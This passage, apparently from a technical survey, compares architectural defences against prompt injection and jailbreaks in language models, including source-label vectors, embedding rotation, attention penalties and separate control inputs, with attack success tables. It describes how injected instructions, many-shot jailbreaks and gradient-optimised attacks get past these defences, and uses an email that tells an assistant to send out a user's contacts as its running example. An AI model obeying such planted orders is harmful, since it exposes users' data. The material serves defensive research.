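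The gain on clean data was much smaller when Zverev and colleagues retested added vectors on Llama 2 13B, using a similar set of clean instruction examples and a benchmark that follows Wu and colleagues' set-up. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with reserved tokens and 44.2% with source vectors. Wu and colleagues' figures for their four main attacks were 49.4% and 33.7%. The two teams used different training settings and different versions of the data, and either could explain the difference. The retest averaged three runs, so it's probably the safer guide to what a developer should expect from vectors alone.

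### Rotating the embedding instead

Zverev and colleagues' own design, ASIDE, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees instead of adding a vector, and leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and replaces every pair $(a,b)$ with $(-b,a)$. The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, since each pair contributes $a(-b)+ba=0$ to their dot product.

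They considered giving data tokens their own embedding table but rejected the idea because it would double the number of embedding parameters and require a lot of training text with every token labeled by role. The rotation has no parameters to learn and reuses the embeddings the model has already learned.

It also changes attention differently. If $R$ is the rotation and $j$ is a data token, the first-layer score from an instruction token $i$ becomes

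$$e_iW(e_jR)^{\top}=e_iWR^{\top}e_j^{\top}.$$

The model in effect uses the matrix $W$ for instructions and $WR^{\top}$ for data. The source can therefore change how much attention a particular word gets, which an added vector can't do in the first layer.

The team fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples. None of the examples contained an attack, so the gains can't come from training on injections. The conventional models had reserved tokens around instructions and data, plus a written explanation of which part was which. These are the average attack success rates over the six models, with the column for added vectors computed from the results for each model:

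| Benchmark | Conventional | Added vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-domain attacks | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-domain attacks | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Rotation had the lowest average on all four benchmarks, and it improved every model on injections into text. The last row is less convincing because two models account for most of the gain. Success rates fell from 45.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 8B and from 24.3% to 10.8% on Mistral 7B, while the other four models changed by less than 5 points in either direction. The conventional version of Qwen3 also varied widely across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

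For attacks that users type themselves, rotation lowered the average success rate by about 9 points on two benchmarks and 2.7 points on a third, but made no difference on a fourth. Quality on ordinary requests stayed about the same.

Zverev and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They found a direction in its internal vectors that separates instructions from other text. In the conventional model, 12% of data tokens and 39% of the tokens in injected instructions activated this direction, compared with 5% and 15% in the model with rotation. When the team gave the injected tokens unrotated embeddings, the model followed the injection almost twice as often, which is direct evidence that the rotation itself matters.

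### Repeating the signal at every layer

With an added vector, the classifier was perfect at the first layer, but in the later layers it did only about as well as on the conventional model. With rotation, it stayed more accurate throughout. If the source signal fades as it passes through the layers, the obvious fix is to add it again.

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, gave each layer its own table of source vectors. With $h_{i,l}$ for the internal vector of token $i$ at the input of layer $l$, the layer receives

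$$h'_{i,l}=h_{i,l}+r_l(s_i).$$

The model adds one more vector after the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so with three source labels and vectors of length 4,096, the method adds $33\times3\times4096$, or about 400,000, parameters, which is 0.005% of the model. Kariyappa and Suh compare the change to moving position encoding from the input to the attention step in every layer.

They trained three base models with markers, with vectors at the input, or with vectors at every layer. They first trained every version to follow instructions, then trained it on examples containing injections, using either ordinary fine-tuning or preference pairs like SecAlign's.

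Hand-written attacks succeeded too rarely to compare the designs, at most 3.8% of the time even against models that had skipped the second round. Attacks optimised with each model's own gradients give a more useful comparison. They succeeded 77.5% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B without the second round, and 99.5% of the time against the other two models.

| Model and second round of training | Markers | Vectors at input | Vectors at every layer |
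|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference pairs | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference pairs | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Vectors at every layer did best in all six comparisons. Kariyappa and Suh report a reduction of 1.6 to 9.2 times compared with the next best design, though in the last row it is only 1.4 times. Vectors at the input did better than markers on the two larger models but worse on the smallest. Quality on ordinary requests mostly held up. The main exception was the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, where it dropped by 4.2%.

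Since the training data was the same within each row, the differences come from the way each model receives the source. It is uncertain how well they would hold up under a longer attack. The search ran for 50 steps against the fine-tuned models and 200 against those trained on preference pairs, and the attacker's loss fell during the search. A defence can also do well in a short search because it slows the optimiser. Longer attacks would show whether the rates in the last column stay low or just rise more slowly.

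Qwen's internal vectors are much larger than Llama's, so source vectors of the usual starting size barely changed them. Kariyappa and Suh had to make the starting values five times larger for Qwen, and they did the same for the version with vectors at the input.

### Role embeddings and many-shot jailbreaks

Experiments on Llama 3 in 2025 compared the input with the intermediate layers for a different attack. A many-shot jailbreak fills the user's message with examples of an assistant misbehaving, so that the model continues the pattern. The loss on the bad reply falls roughly as a power of the number of examples $n$,

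$$L(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

and a lower loss means a more probable reply. Ordinary fine-tuning against these attacks raises $C$ but hardly changes $k$, so an attacker can make up for it with a longer prompt.

The exponent $k$ matters more than $C$. With $C=8$ and $k=0.5$, the loss reaches 1, which corresponds to a probability of 37%, after 64 examples. Doubling $C$ raises the number of examples needed to 256, while halving $k$ raises it to 4,096, which may no longer fit in the prompt.

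The researchers used the model's existing embedding of the word "user" as the vector for user text and its embedding of "assistant" as the vector for the model's replies. They fine-tuned on only about 2,000 examples, and trained a control model on the same examples without the vectors. Adding the vectors at the input flattened the curve more than the control training did, and adding them at almost every layer flattened it further. This agrees with Kariyappa and Suh's results, which were for a different kind of attack.

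Adding vectors at nearly every layer also made the model worse than the control at continuing harmless number sequences. This is unsurprising, because continuing a sequence relies on learning from examples in the prompt, the same ability the jailbreak exploits. These results were interim, and the researchers hoped to avoid the problem by introducing the vectors at the start of post-training.

They also pointed out how this training can fail. At first the new vectors disturb the model and raise its loss. The model may reduce the loss most quickly by learning to subtract the vectors, which restores its old behaviour and discards the source label. The training data therefore needs enough examples where the label helps predict the right reply.

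### A penalty inside attention

Zhang and colleagues combine an added vector with a direct change to attention. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer has four source classes, which they call rings: the system prompt is ring 0, the model's own output is ring 1, the user's text and other permitted material is ring 2, and untrusted outside text is ring 3. The input at each position is

$$h_i=E(x_i)+\alpha\,r(s_i),$$

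where $\alpha$ is a single learned number that starts at 0.1. They added it because the model rescales each vector to a standard size immediately afterwards, so only the relative sizes of the two parts matter. If the embeddings grow during fine-tuning, the source vector's share shrinks, and a larger $\alpha$ can restore it.

The attention score at every layer also gets a learned term that depends only on the two sources:

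$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+b(s_i,s_j).$$

This has the same effect as the source-to-source term in the expansion, but the model doesn't have to build it from vectors that may fade. All layers and heads share the same 16 values of $b$. The values for the model's output and the user's text attending to untrusted text start at a large negative number $-\delta$, and the rest start at zero. The value for the user's text is negative because a user's message that comes after an untrusted document could otherwise absorb the document's content and pass it on to the reply.

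Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples to adapt the model to the new components. The second uses 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of which contain an injection that the model should ignore. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a model on the same task data without any of the source components. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, first on held-out examples of the kind used in training and then on two unfamiliar sets. The last column shows the results when the team set the attention term $b$ to zero after training.

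| Test set | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Full design | Full design, $b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, held-out | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 72.0% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, and for practically all of it on familiar attacks. The architecture helps on unfamiliar ones. Its largest advantage over fine-tuning alone was on Mistral-7B, where attacks from another unfamiliar set succeeded 17.8% of the time without the source components and 0.03% of the time with them.

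Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last column that the attention term is the main source of protection. The model clearly depends on the term, since without it the model did much worse than one with no defence. But the model was trained with the term in place, so it never had to learn to ignore untrusted text by other means. Removing the term afterwards doesn't show how well a model trained with source vectors alone would do. The team also didn't remove the vectors while keeping the attention term, so these results don't show whether the vectors contribute anything.

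Skipping the first stage of training barely affected attack success but greatly reduced quality. The full design had a win rate of 48.8% against the original Llama model, where 50% means equal quality. Without the first stage, the win rate was 28.7%.

The most serious limitation is that the training labels are more precise than those an application could assign. In the second stage, the team inserted an injected instruction into ordinary material and labelled only the inserted words as untrusted, leaving the user's label on the surrounding text. A model trained this way can rely on the untrusted label to find the attack. An application that receives the supplier's email can identify only the whole message as external, so it would have to label all of it as untrusted. The attention term would then suppress the new meeting day along with the malicious request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge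 that the design suppresses legitimate text in ring 3 as unconditionally as malicious text. They suggest finer classes of source, or a weaker penalty combined with a separate detector.

The zeros in the table therefore apply to an easier problem than the email assistant's, as do their jailbreak results. When they placed harmful requests in the untrusted ring, none succeeded on the three models tested, but a design that suppresses everything in that ring should produce this result. Wu and colleagues, Zverev and colleagues, and Kariyappa and Suh all attempted the harder task of making a model use the data while ignoring the instructions in it.

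### Attacks tuned to the defended model

Besides testing fixed attacks, which represent attackers who don't know about the defence, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write injections and refine them over several attempts against each of the three Llama-3-8B models. Source vectors lowered the success rate from 60.1% to 42.8% for the model trained mostly on ordinary chats, and from 86.5% to 65.4% for the one with additional system-prompt examples. For the model trained on conflicting instructions, the rate fell only from 34.6% to 30.3%, which again suggests that much of the benefit overlaps with that of fine-tuning.

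The vectors gave essentially no protection against adaptive jailbreaks, where a user tries to get a harmful answer. The models gave safe replies to at most 4% of 50 harmful requests, with or without the vectors. Wu and colleagues hadn't expected an improvement, because a source label distinguishes one speaker from another, and these requests come from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

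Zhang and colleagues ran two gradient-based attacks for 2,000 steps each on Llama-3-8B. The first succeeded 50.7% of the time with no defence, 3.2% after fine-tuning alone and 1.4% with the full design. The second succeeded 48.4%, 19.7% and 1.6% of the time in the same three conditions, according to the results table, though the paper's text has slightly different figures for the first and last. The second attack is better evidence for the architecture, since fine-tuning alone left about one attempt in five successful. In both cases the attacker looked for a single text that would work on many prompts. Kariyappa and Suh's attacker had the easier task of fitting a new text to each prompt.

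Zhang and colleagues explain the low rates by saying that an attacker can't change the source label, however cleverly the text is written. That is true, but a token's attention score is the sum of the label's penalty and a part that depends on the token's content. If $\delta$ is 10, an untrusted token whose content raises its score by 10 gets back all the weight it lost to the penalty. The attacker chooses the content, and the formula doesn't limit how much it can raise the score. A larger $\delta$ makes the attack harder, but it also makes the model less able to read the document it was supposed to summarise.

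## A control input that the text cannot write to

In the designs so far, the mark and the text share one input, so a long or hostile text can compete with the mark in the same attention computation. Castillo and colleagues give the model a second input for control. An encoder reads the control information, and the decoder, which writes the text, can attend to the encoder's output but can't change it. Their preprint describes two models built from scratch with this design, Mancelle-3B (3 billion parameters) and Mancelle-400M (412 million).

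A control input needs a vocabulary. Dearnaley's tags required listing the categories of behaviour before pretraining, and adding a category meant pretraining again. Castillo and colleagues hoped to avoid most of this work by starting with a very large set of categories taken from another language model's internals.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard form. For an internal vector $x$, the network computes

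$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises activity in $f(x)$, so most entries of $f(x)$ end up at zero. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction called a feature. If only entries 12 and 300 are active, with values 3 and 1, then $\hat{x}=3d_{12}+d_{300}+b_{\text{dec}}$. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as passages about loans, and people name them by reading the texts that activate them most.

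Castillo and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Many of its features are redundant or impossible to interpret, so they reduced the set in several steps:

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| All features | 65,536 |
| Dropping rare, very common and unclear features | 16,261 |
| Merging near-synonyms | 4,304 groups |
| Merging related groups | 1,714 groups |
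| Choosing the groups that best cover the corpus | 844 units |

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which features were clear enough to keep. The team checked 150 of them by hand and agreed with about 80% of the model's decisions. The last step was necessary because a stretch of text still activated 423 groups on average, most of them generic. The 844 remaining units cover 7,208 features, and half of the units contain five features or fewer. Mancelle-400M predates this step and has 2,074 units.

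### A signal for every segment

The pretraining text was 54 billion tokens of educational web pages, repeated almost ten times for the larger model. The team cut each page into segments of about 256 tokens and ran every segment through Gemma separately, so that its features would describe that segment and not the text before it. If $G_i$ is the set of features in unit $i$, and $h_{n,\ell}$ is the activation of feature $n$ at position $\ell$, the unit's activation on segment $y$ is

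$$z_i(y)=\max_{n\in G_i}\ \max_{\ell}\ h_{n,\ell}(y).$$

The unit counts as active if $z_i(y)>0$, so a single word anywhere in the segment can activate it. About 100 of the 844 units are active in a typical segment.

The signal $F$ that the model receives marks 1 to 48 of the most strongly active units as present and up to 48 inactive units as absent, averaging about a dozen of each, and omits the rest. The counts are random to prevent the model from depending on a list of a particular length. A segment can have up to 96 marks, on subjects that nobody had to judge good or bad, whereas each of Korbak and colleagues' sentences had one good or bad token.

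### One-way attention

Each marked unit becomes a token for the encoder. Unit $i$ enters as its learned embedding $u_i$ if it is present and as $u_i+n$ if it is absent, where the vector $n$ is the same for all units. The design adds a label to an embedding only here. Unlike source vectors or the rotation in ASIDE, the signal does not change the text embeddings and reaches the decoder through attention.

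The encoder has as many layers as the decoder, 27 in the larger model. Let $S_j$ be the encoder's output for segment $j$, and $T_j$ the decoder's vectors for the text of that segment. Every decoder layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(T_jW_Q)(S_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)S_jW_V.$$

The mechanism is the cross-attention of the original transformer, except that the encoder takes the control signal as input instead of a sentence to translate. A mask lets each segment attend only to its own signal, and no information passes from the decoder to the encoder.

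The softmax runs only over the marks, so twelve marks with equal scores each get a weight of one twelfth, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 10,000. A control token in the text stream shares its softmax with the text tokens, so its weight can shrink as the prompt gets longer.

The text can still influence the outcome in two ways. Its queries affect which marks get the most weight, and the decoder combines the result with what it gathers from the text by ordinary attention. The text can't rewrite the signal, but the architecture doesn't force the model to act on it, so whether the model does depends on training.

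### Why the model learns to use the signal

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}.$$

The first is the usual loss for predicting text, with the signal as an extra condition. For a document of $N$ tokens in $J$ segments, with $c_j$ for the text before segment $j$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{\ell}\log p_\theta(y_{j,\ell}\mid c_j,\,y_{j,<\ell},\,f_{\le j}).$$

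The other part trains the model to predict which units will be active in the next segment.

In training, the signal comes from the very segment that the model has to predict, so it gives away part of the answer. Castillo and colleagues measure this leak with entropy, which is the lowest average loss that any model could reach. Call the earlier text $C$ and the next segment $Y$. For a model that uses the signal, the average loss over a segment is

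$$H(Y\mid C,F)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid C,F)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid C,F)\big).$$

The KL term measures the model's own errors and is zero for a perfect model. A model that ignores the signal can't get below $H(Y\mid C)$. The difference between the two lower limits is

$$H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,F)=I(Y;F\mid C).$$

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is what the signal reveals about the next segment that the earlier text doesn't.

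Suppose the next segment is equally likely to be about loans or ecology, and each subject has four equally likely continuations. The entropy of these eight possibilities is 3 bits. A signal that identifies the subject leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, so it reduces the model's uncertainty by 1 bit. If the earlier text already makes loans 99% likely, the signal reduces the uncertainty by only 0.08 bits, and training does much less to make the model use it.

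The argument explains why a model would learn to use such a signal, but it applies equally to marks written into the text before each segment. The case for a separate encoder has to come from tests where the text conflicts with the signal.

### Splicing documents

Web pages mostly stay on one subject, so the earlier text usually resembles the second case in that example. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the training documents at 15% of segment boundaries, 63 million in all for the larger model, and shuffled the continuations. A page about loans may now continue with ecology, so the earlier text predicts the wrong subject and the model can get the right one only from the signal.

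They also chose the units marked absent differently at these cuts. Elsewhere, these units are a random sample of the inactive ones, which gives the model little information because most units are inactive anyway. At a cut, they are the units that the original continuation would have activated most strongly compared with the new one, so the signal rules out the continuation that the earlier text suggests.

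CTRL's training data had hardly any cases where the code and the text disagreed. Splicing creates millions of them. In a comparison of 400M-parameter models, splicing increased steering at full strength by 12.2%, so most of the steering comes from the rest of the method. Splicing didn't affect fluency, hardly changed scores on general tests, and didn't clearly make the model more robust to attack.

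### When nobody sets the signal

After training, the model has no next segment from which to compute a signal, but it never saw a segment without a signal in training, so it predicts its own. A linear layer on top of the decoder scores every unit at each position, and the program takes each unit's highest score in the current segment. It marks the units that rank highest by this score as present in the next segment and those that rank lowest as absent. Segments are shorter in conversations, so the signal changes about every two sentences.

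The model computes this predicted signal $\hat{F}$ from the earlier text, so $I(Y;\hat{F}\mid C)=0$ and the signal doesn't improve the model's predictions. It only keeps the control input in use, so that an operator can take over that input.

An operator can take over the signal by blending the model's predicted scores with a target for the desired concept. The strength of the blend runs from 0, which uses only the prediction, to 6, which uses only the target. The table shows scores from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appears in Mancelle-3B's resulting replies and for their quality, which combines fluency and attention to the user's instruction.

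| Strength | Operator's share of the blend | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 3 | half | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 4 | two thirds | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| 5 | five sixths | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | all | 1.31 | 1.19 |

Half strength has almost no effect. Strong control requires the operator to override nearly all of the model's own prediction, and at full strength the signal stays the same from one segment to the next, regardless of the conversation. A gentler version, which removes only the predicted marks that contradict the target, reached a concept score of 0.95.

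The predicted signal also brings back the weakness that the separate input was meant to remove, because it depends on text that someone else may have written, as does the guess about the source in the mixture identity. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the signal, though they expect this to require access to the model's weights.

### Steering compared with Pythia and Qwen

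After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million conversations. In 29% of them, GPT-4.1 mini had answered an ordinary question in terms of an unrelated concept without naming the concept. The team dropped replies in which this changed a factual answer. They chose the older GPT-4.1 mini over GPT-5.6 Luna to write the replies because the concepts changed the features of its replies more.

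The tests work in a similar way. In one, the user asks why Kobe beef is so expensive and the concept is loans and mortgages. At full strength, Mancelle-3B compared the beef to "a blue-chip stock with favorable credit risk". The tests used 100 concepts that the team had kept out of training, with ten instructions for each, and GPT-5.6 Luna rated replies from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. Its concept ratings were identical to human ratings 60% of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other, but its fluency ratings were identical only 42% of the time.

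The operator's target can come from 144 example texts, half with the concept and half without, or from a one-sentence description. The closest comparison is Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size, which the team fine-tuned on the conversations without themes. They also trained two versions of it on the themed conversations, with the concept written into the prompt as an instruction in one and as a SteerLM-style list of attributes in the other. Qwen2.5-3B is a much stronger model, pretrained on more than 20 times as much text.

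| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, target from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, target from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia trained on themes, instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia trained on themes, attribute list | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

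Mancelle-3B steers about as strongly as a prompted Qwen, since the difference of 0.11 is within the noise, but its replies are far less fluent. The fourth row shows that an ordinary model fine-tuned to express concepts can do so more strongly than Mancelle-3B, although that model had the advantage of instructions that took the same form in training and in the test. Even so, steering strength alone is no reason to build a separate input.

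Castillo and colleagues also tried adding a steering vector to the internal states of the ordinary models. On Pythia, this raised the concept score to 1.11 only by making the text incoherent, with a fluency of 0.03. They did not test steering with sparse autoencoder features on a finished model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that this method works substantially better than earlier tests indicated.

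### Attacks on the steering

In these tests, the attacker adds something to the user's message to make the concept disappear while keeping the reply fluent. One attacker is a language model that revises its text after seeing the replies. Another is a model trained by reinforcement learning against each target. A third has access to the model's weights and optimises input vectors that needn't match any real token. Higher numbers in the table mean more robust steering. The first and last columns give the share of the concept score that remained, and the middle column gives the share of steered concepts that the attacker failed to break.

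| Model and method | Revised text | Trained attacker | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, target from examples | 92% | 95% | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, target from a sentence | 88% | 97% | 81% |
| Pythia trained on themes, instruction | 85% | 55% | 33% |
| Pythia trained on themes, attribute list | 73% | 67% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 26% | 5% | 45% |

The prompted Qwen did even worse against revised text than 26% suggests. Its score fell to 0.32, and Qwen scores 0.29 without steering, so the attack removed nearly all of the steering effect. Pythia trained on themes with an instruction held up well against that attack, scoring 1.41 to Mancelle-3B's 1.23. The stronger attacks reversed this order. With optimised vectors, Pythia's score fell to 0.56 and Mancelle-3B's only to 1.06.

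This is good evidence that a signal outside the text is harder to override from inside it. But the team attacked Mancelle-3B with the control input at full strength, where the operator's target fixes the signal for the reply. The results don't show what happens at intermediate settings, where the model predicts part of the signal itself and hostile text could shift that part. The team also tried only to remove a theme from a reply, and nobody has yet tested whether the control input stops an assistant from obeying an order in an email.

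The separate input protects against people who can only send text, but this advantage disappears when an attacker runs a modified copy of the model and writes directly into its internal states. Each Mancelle-3B token also selects 14 extra vectors that enter at different layers, and an attacker who could set those vectors freely reduced the concept score to 28% of its original value. When the attacker had to use blends of real tokens, about 90% remained. Counter-steering inside the network, limited to strengths that kept the replies reasonably fluent, removed up to 39% of the concept from Mancelle-3B and up to 11% from the prompted Qwen.

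### The controlled test at 400 million parameters

Pythia and Qwen had different training data from Mancelle-3B, so the fairest comparison uses smaller models that the team trained itself. The team compared Mancelle-400M with two decoder-only models that had the same source documents, number of training steps and fine-tuning conversations. One has 399 million parameters, to match Mancelle-400M's total. The other is Mancelle-400M without its encoder and cross-attention, which leaves 286 million. In the table, LoRA means a small set of extra weights trained separately for each concept.

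| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M, target from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| 399M decoder, instruction in the prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| 399M decoder, LoRA | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 399M decoder, steering vector | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 286M decoder, instruction in the prompt | 0.84 | 1.45 | 0.89 |

With the same data, the model with a control input steers far more strongly than either comparison model at similar fluency. After four kinds of attack, its concept score was still between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on either comparison model ended above 0.93. The comparison models kept a similar share of their scores but started with much weaker steering, so the test is better evidence that the control input gives stronger steering than that it makes steering more robust.

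Even this comparison changes two things, because the decoder-only models lacked the separate input and also never saw the feature labels. They were apparently fine-tuned on the themed replies with nothing in the prompt to explain the themes, so they could not learn what Pythia learned from the same kind of data. A better control would be a model trained in the same way as Mancelle-400M, but with the same marks written into the text before each segment, as CTRL did with its codes. If Mancelle-400M still resisted attacks better than that model, the separation itself would explain the difference. Until someone runs this test, the case for separation rests on the 3B comparison with fine-tuned Pythia, where the pretraining also differed.

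### General ability and other costs

Mancelle-3B is weak by current standards. On a combined score for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it reached 0.317, against 0.338 for fine-tuned Pythia and 0.431 for Qwen2.5-3B. Castillo and colleagues attribute the difference from Pythia to the repeated training data. Repetition can't explain the gap at 400M, where the models trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. Mancelle-400M scored 0.154, while the 399M decoder scored 0.221 and the smaller 286M decoder scored 0.213.

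One possible cause is that the model always had an accurate signal in pretraining but has to rely on its own predictions in use. An older version of Mancelle-3B scored 0.630 when the team computed the signal from the correct answers. That signal reveals much of the answer, so the score is weak evidence of what better predictions could achieve, but it shows how much the model's answers depend on the signal.

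Labelling took only 5 to 10% of the computing budget because the team reused the same labelled text many times. They estimate that labelling for a run without repetition would take about half as much compute as pretraining. The vocabulary is also fixed once pretraining starts. An operator can combine the 844 units to describe a new concept, but can't control a distinction that Gemma's features miss or that the selection dropped.

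Someone also has to choose the target, and describing it in a sentence is convenient but unreliable for prohibitions. When the team described a concept as something to avoid, the model moved towards it, probably because the description still matched the units for that concept. Reversing the concept's target worked much better. An operator who asks for replies "without personal data" might therefore get more personal data, unless the software detects that the request is a prohibition.

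### A second route to the system prompt

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a model around a new input. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, added a similar route to finished models. The original weights stay frozen, and new cross-attention blocks go between some of the layers. Every token supplies a query, but only the tokens of the system prompt supply keys and values:

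$$X'=X+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(X_{\text{sys}}W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)X_{\text{sys}}W_V\,W_O,$$

where $M$ is the mask that hides later tokens. A small network follows each attention step. $W_O$ and the small network's output matrix start at zero, so at first the new blocks do nothing. The system prompt comes before the user's text, and tokens can only attend to earlier ones, so the user can't change the vectors that this route carries.

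Li tried ten arrangements on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and found that a few blocks late in the network usually gave the best results for their size. Five blocks added 12% to the parameter count and made generation 12 to 13% slower. Li then added the same arrangement to Llama-3.1-8B and built a control model with ordinary blocks of equal size in the same places. Both models were trained on 50,000 general examples.

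| Test | Original Llama | Ordinary blocks | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, instructions followed | 71.2% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| SysBench, system prompt followed over several turns | 60.8% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| System instruction followed after a long text | 41.4% | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| IH-Challenge, conflicts resolved correctly | 11.1% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| InjecAgent, attack success | 82.0% | 71.6% | 81.9% |
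| Many-shot jailbreaks, attack success | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.0% |
| TensorTrust, attack success | 7.8% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

Cross-attention did better than the ordinary blocks on most tests, although it stopped far fewer injections in tool results. It mostly did slightly worse than the original model, and many-shot jailbreaks succeeded two and a half times as often. It also followed system instructions less often than the original model after a long text, where a dedicated route ought to help most. Li trained each version once, so small differences may be due to chance.

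The information argument suggests why the route achieved so little. The system prompt is already part of the earlier text $C$, so a second path to it gives the model no information that it couldn't get through ordinary attention. In Mancelle's pretraining, by contrast, some of the information the model needed was available only from the signal. Training a retrofitted model on conflicts between the system prompt and the user might push it to use the new route more, but Li's training data was not designed for that.

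User text still passes through every ordinary attention layer, and Li says that the route is not a hard security boundary. Unless the application supplies the system prompt's boundaries, Li's program finds them from role markers and relies on the tokenizer to keep forged markers out.

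## In-text markers, added vectors and separate inputs compared

Adding a separate input doesn't by itself solve the problems of in-text markers, as Li's second route to the system prompt shows. The table compares the three designs on points that matter to someone building an assistant.

| | Tokens in the text | Vector added to every token | Separate control input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the signal | The application, and outsiders if the tokenizer turns their text into reserved tokens | The application | The operator, or the model itself where the operator sets nothing |
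| Where it acts | At its own position, and on later tokens through attention | At every labelled token | At every position, through cross-attention |
| What it can express | Anything a person can write | Two to four kinds of source in the designs tested | Combinations of 844 features in Mancelle-3B |
| Retraining | None for existing markers, a few vectors or fine-tuning for new ones | Usually fine-tuning | Pretraining from scratch |
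| What the serving software supplies | The chat template, with outside text tokenized separately | A source label for every token, and a modified model | A target for the features, and an encoder to process it |
| Label on the model's own output | The assistant marker before it | Often a label of its own | None, since the signal describes content and not source |

### The supplier's email in each design

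Suppose a tool returns a supplier's email that moves a meeting to Thursday and also instructs the assistant to send out the user's contact list. With in-text markers, the defence depends on a tokenizer that encodes forged markers as ordinary subwords and on post-training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in tool output. But many configurations do not protect tool markers against forgery, and Ye and colleagues found that a model can mistake an instruction written in a user's style for the user's own, even between genuine tool markers. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) cites results on PIArena, a benchmark of instructions planted in retrieved passages, where frontier models followed 31 to 92% of the planted instructions.

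An added vector gives the meeting day and the order the same label, and Zhang and colleagues' attention penalty would suppress both. Penman's design suits the email better. The application marks a span of text, and small networks called adapters correct the internal vectors of the marked tokens at the input of every layer but the first. The model's own weights stay frozen. With $h$ for a token's internal vector and $n(h)$ for the same vector rescaled to a standard size, each adapter computes

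$$h\leftarrow h+W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g\,n(h))\odot W_{\text{in}}\,n(h)\big),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A fixed vector for each layer, as in Kariyappa and Suh's design, would push every marked token in the same direction. Here the correction depends on $h$, so it can differ between the order and the meeting day.

Penman trained the adapters on passages with harmless instructions planted in them. The target was the frozen model's reply to the same passage without the planted instruction, which teaches the model to use a passage but ignore any instructions in it. On a reading test, the model scored 48.4 with the passage marked and 48.8 without the mark. It also quoted all 500 held-out marked passages exactly, so it could probably still read the new meeting day from a marked passage.

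The injected order could still get through if the attacker found the right wording, because the text can't remove the mark but does influence the vectors from which the adapters compute their correction. When a second model rewrote the injections to get around the defence, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% against the undefended model. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 test items, and on 14% after Penman trained the adapters against such attacks.

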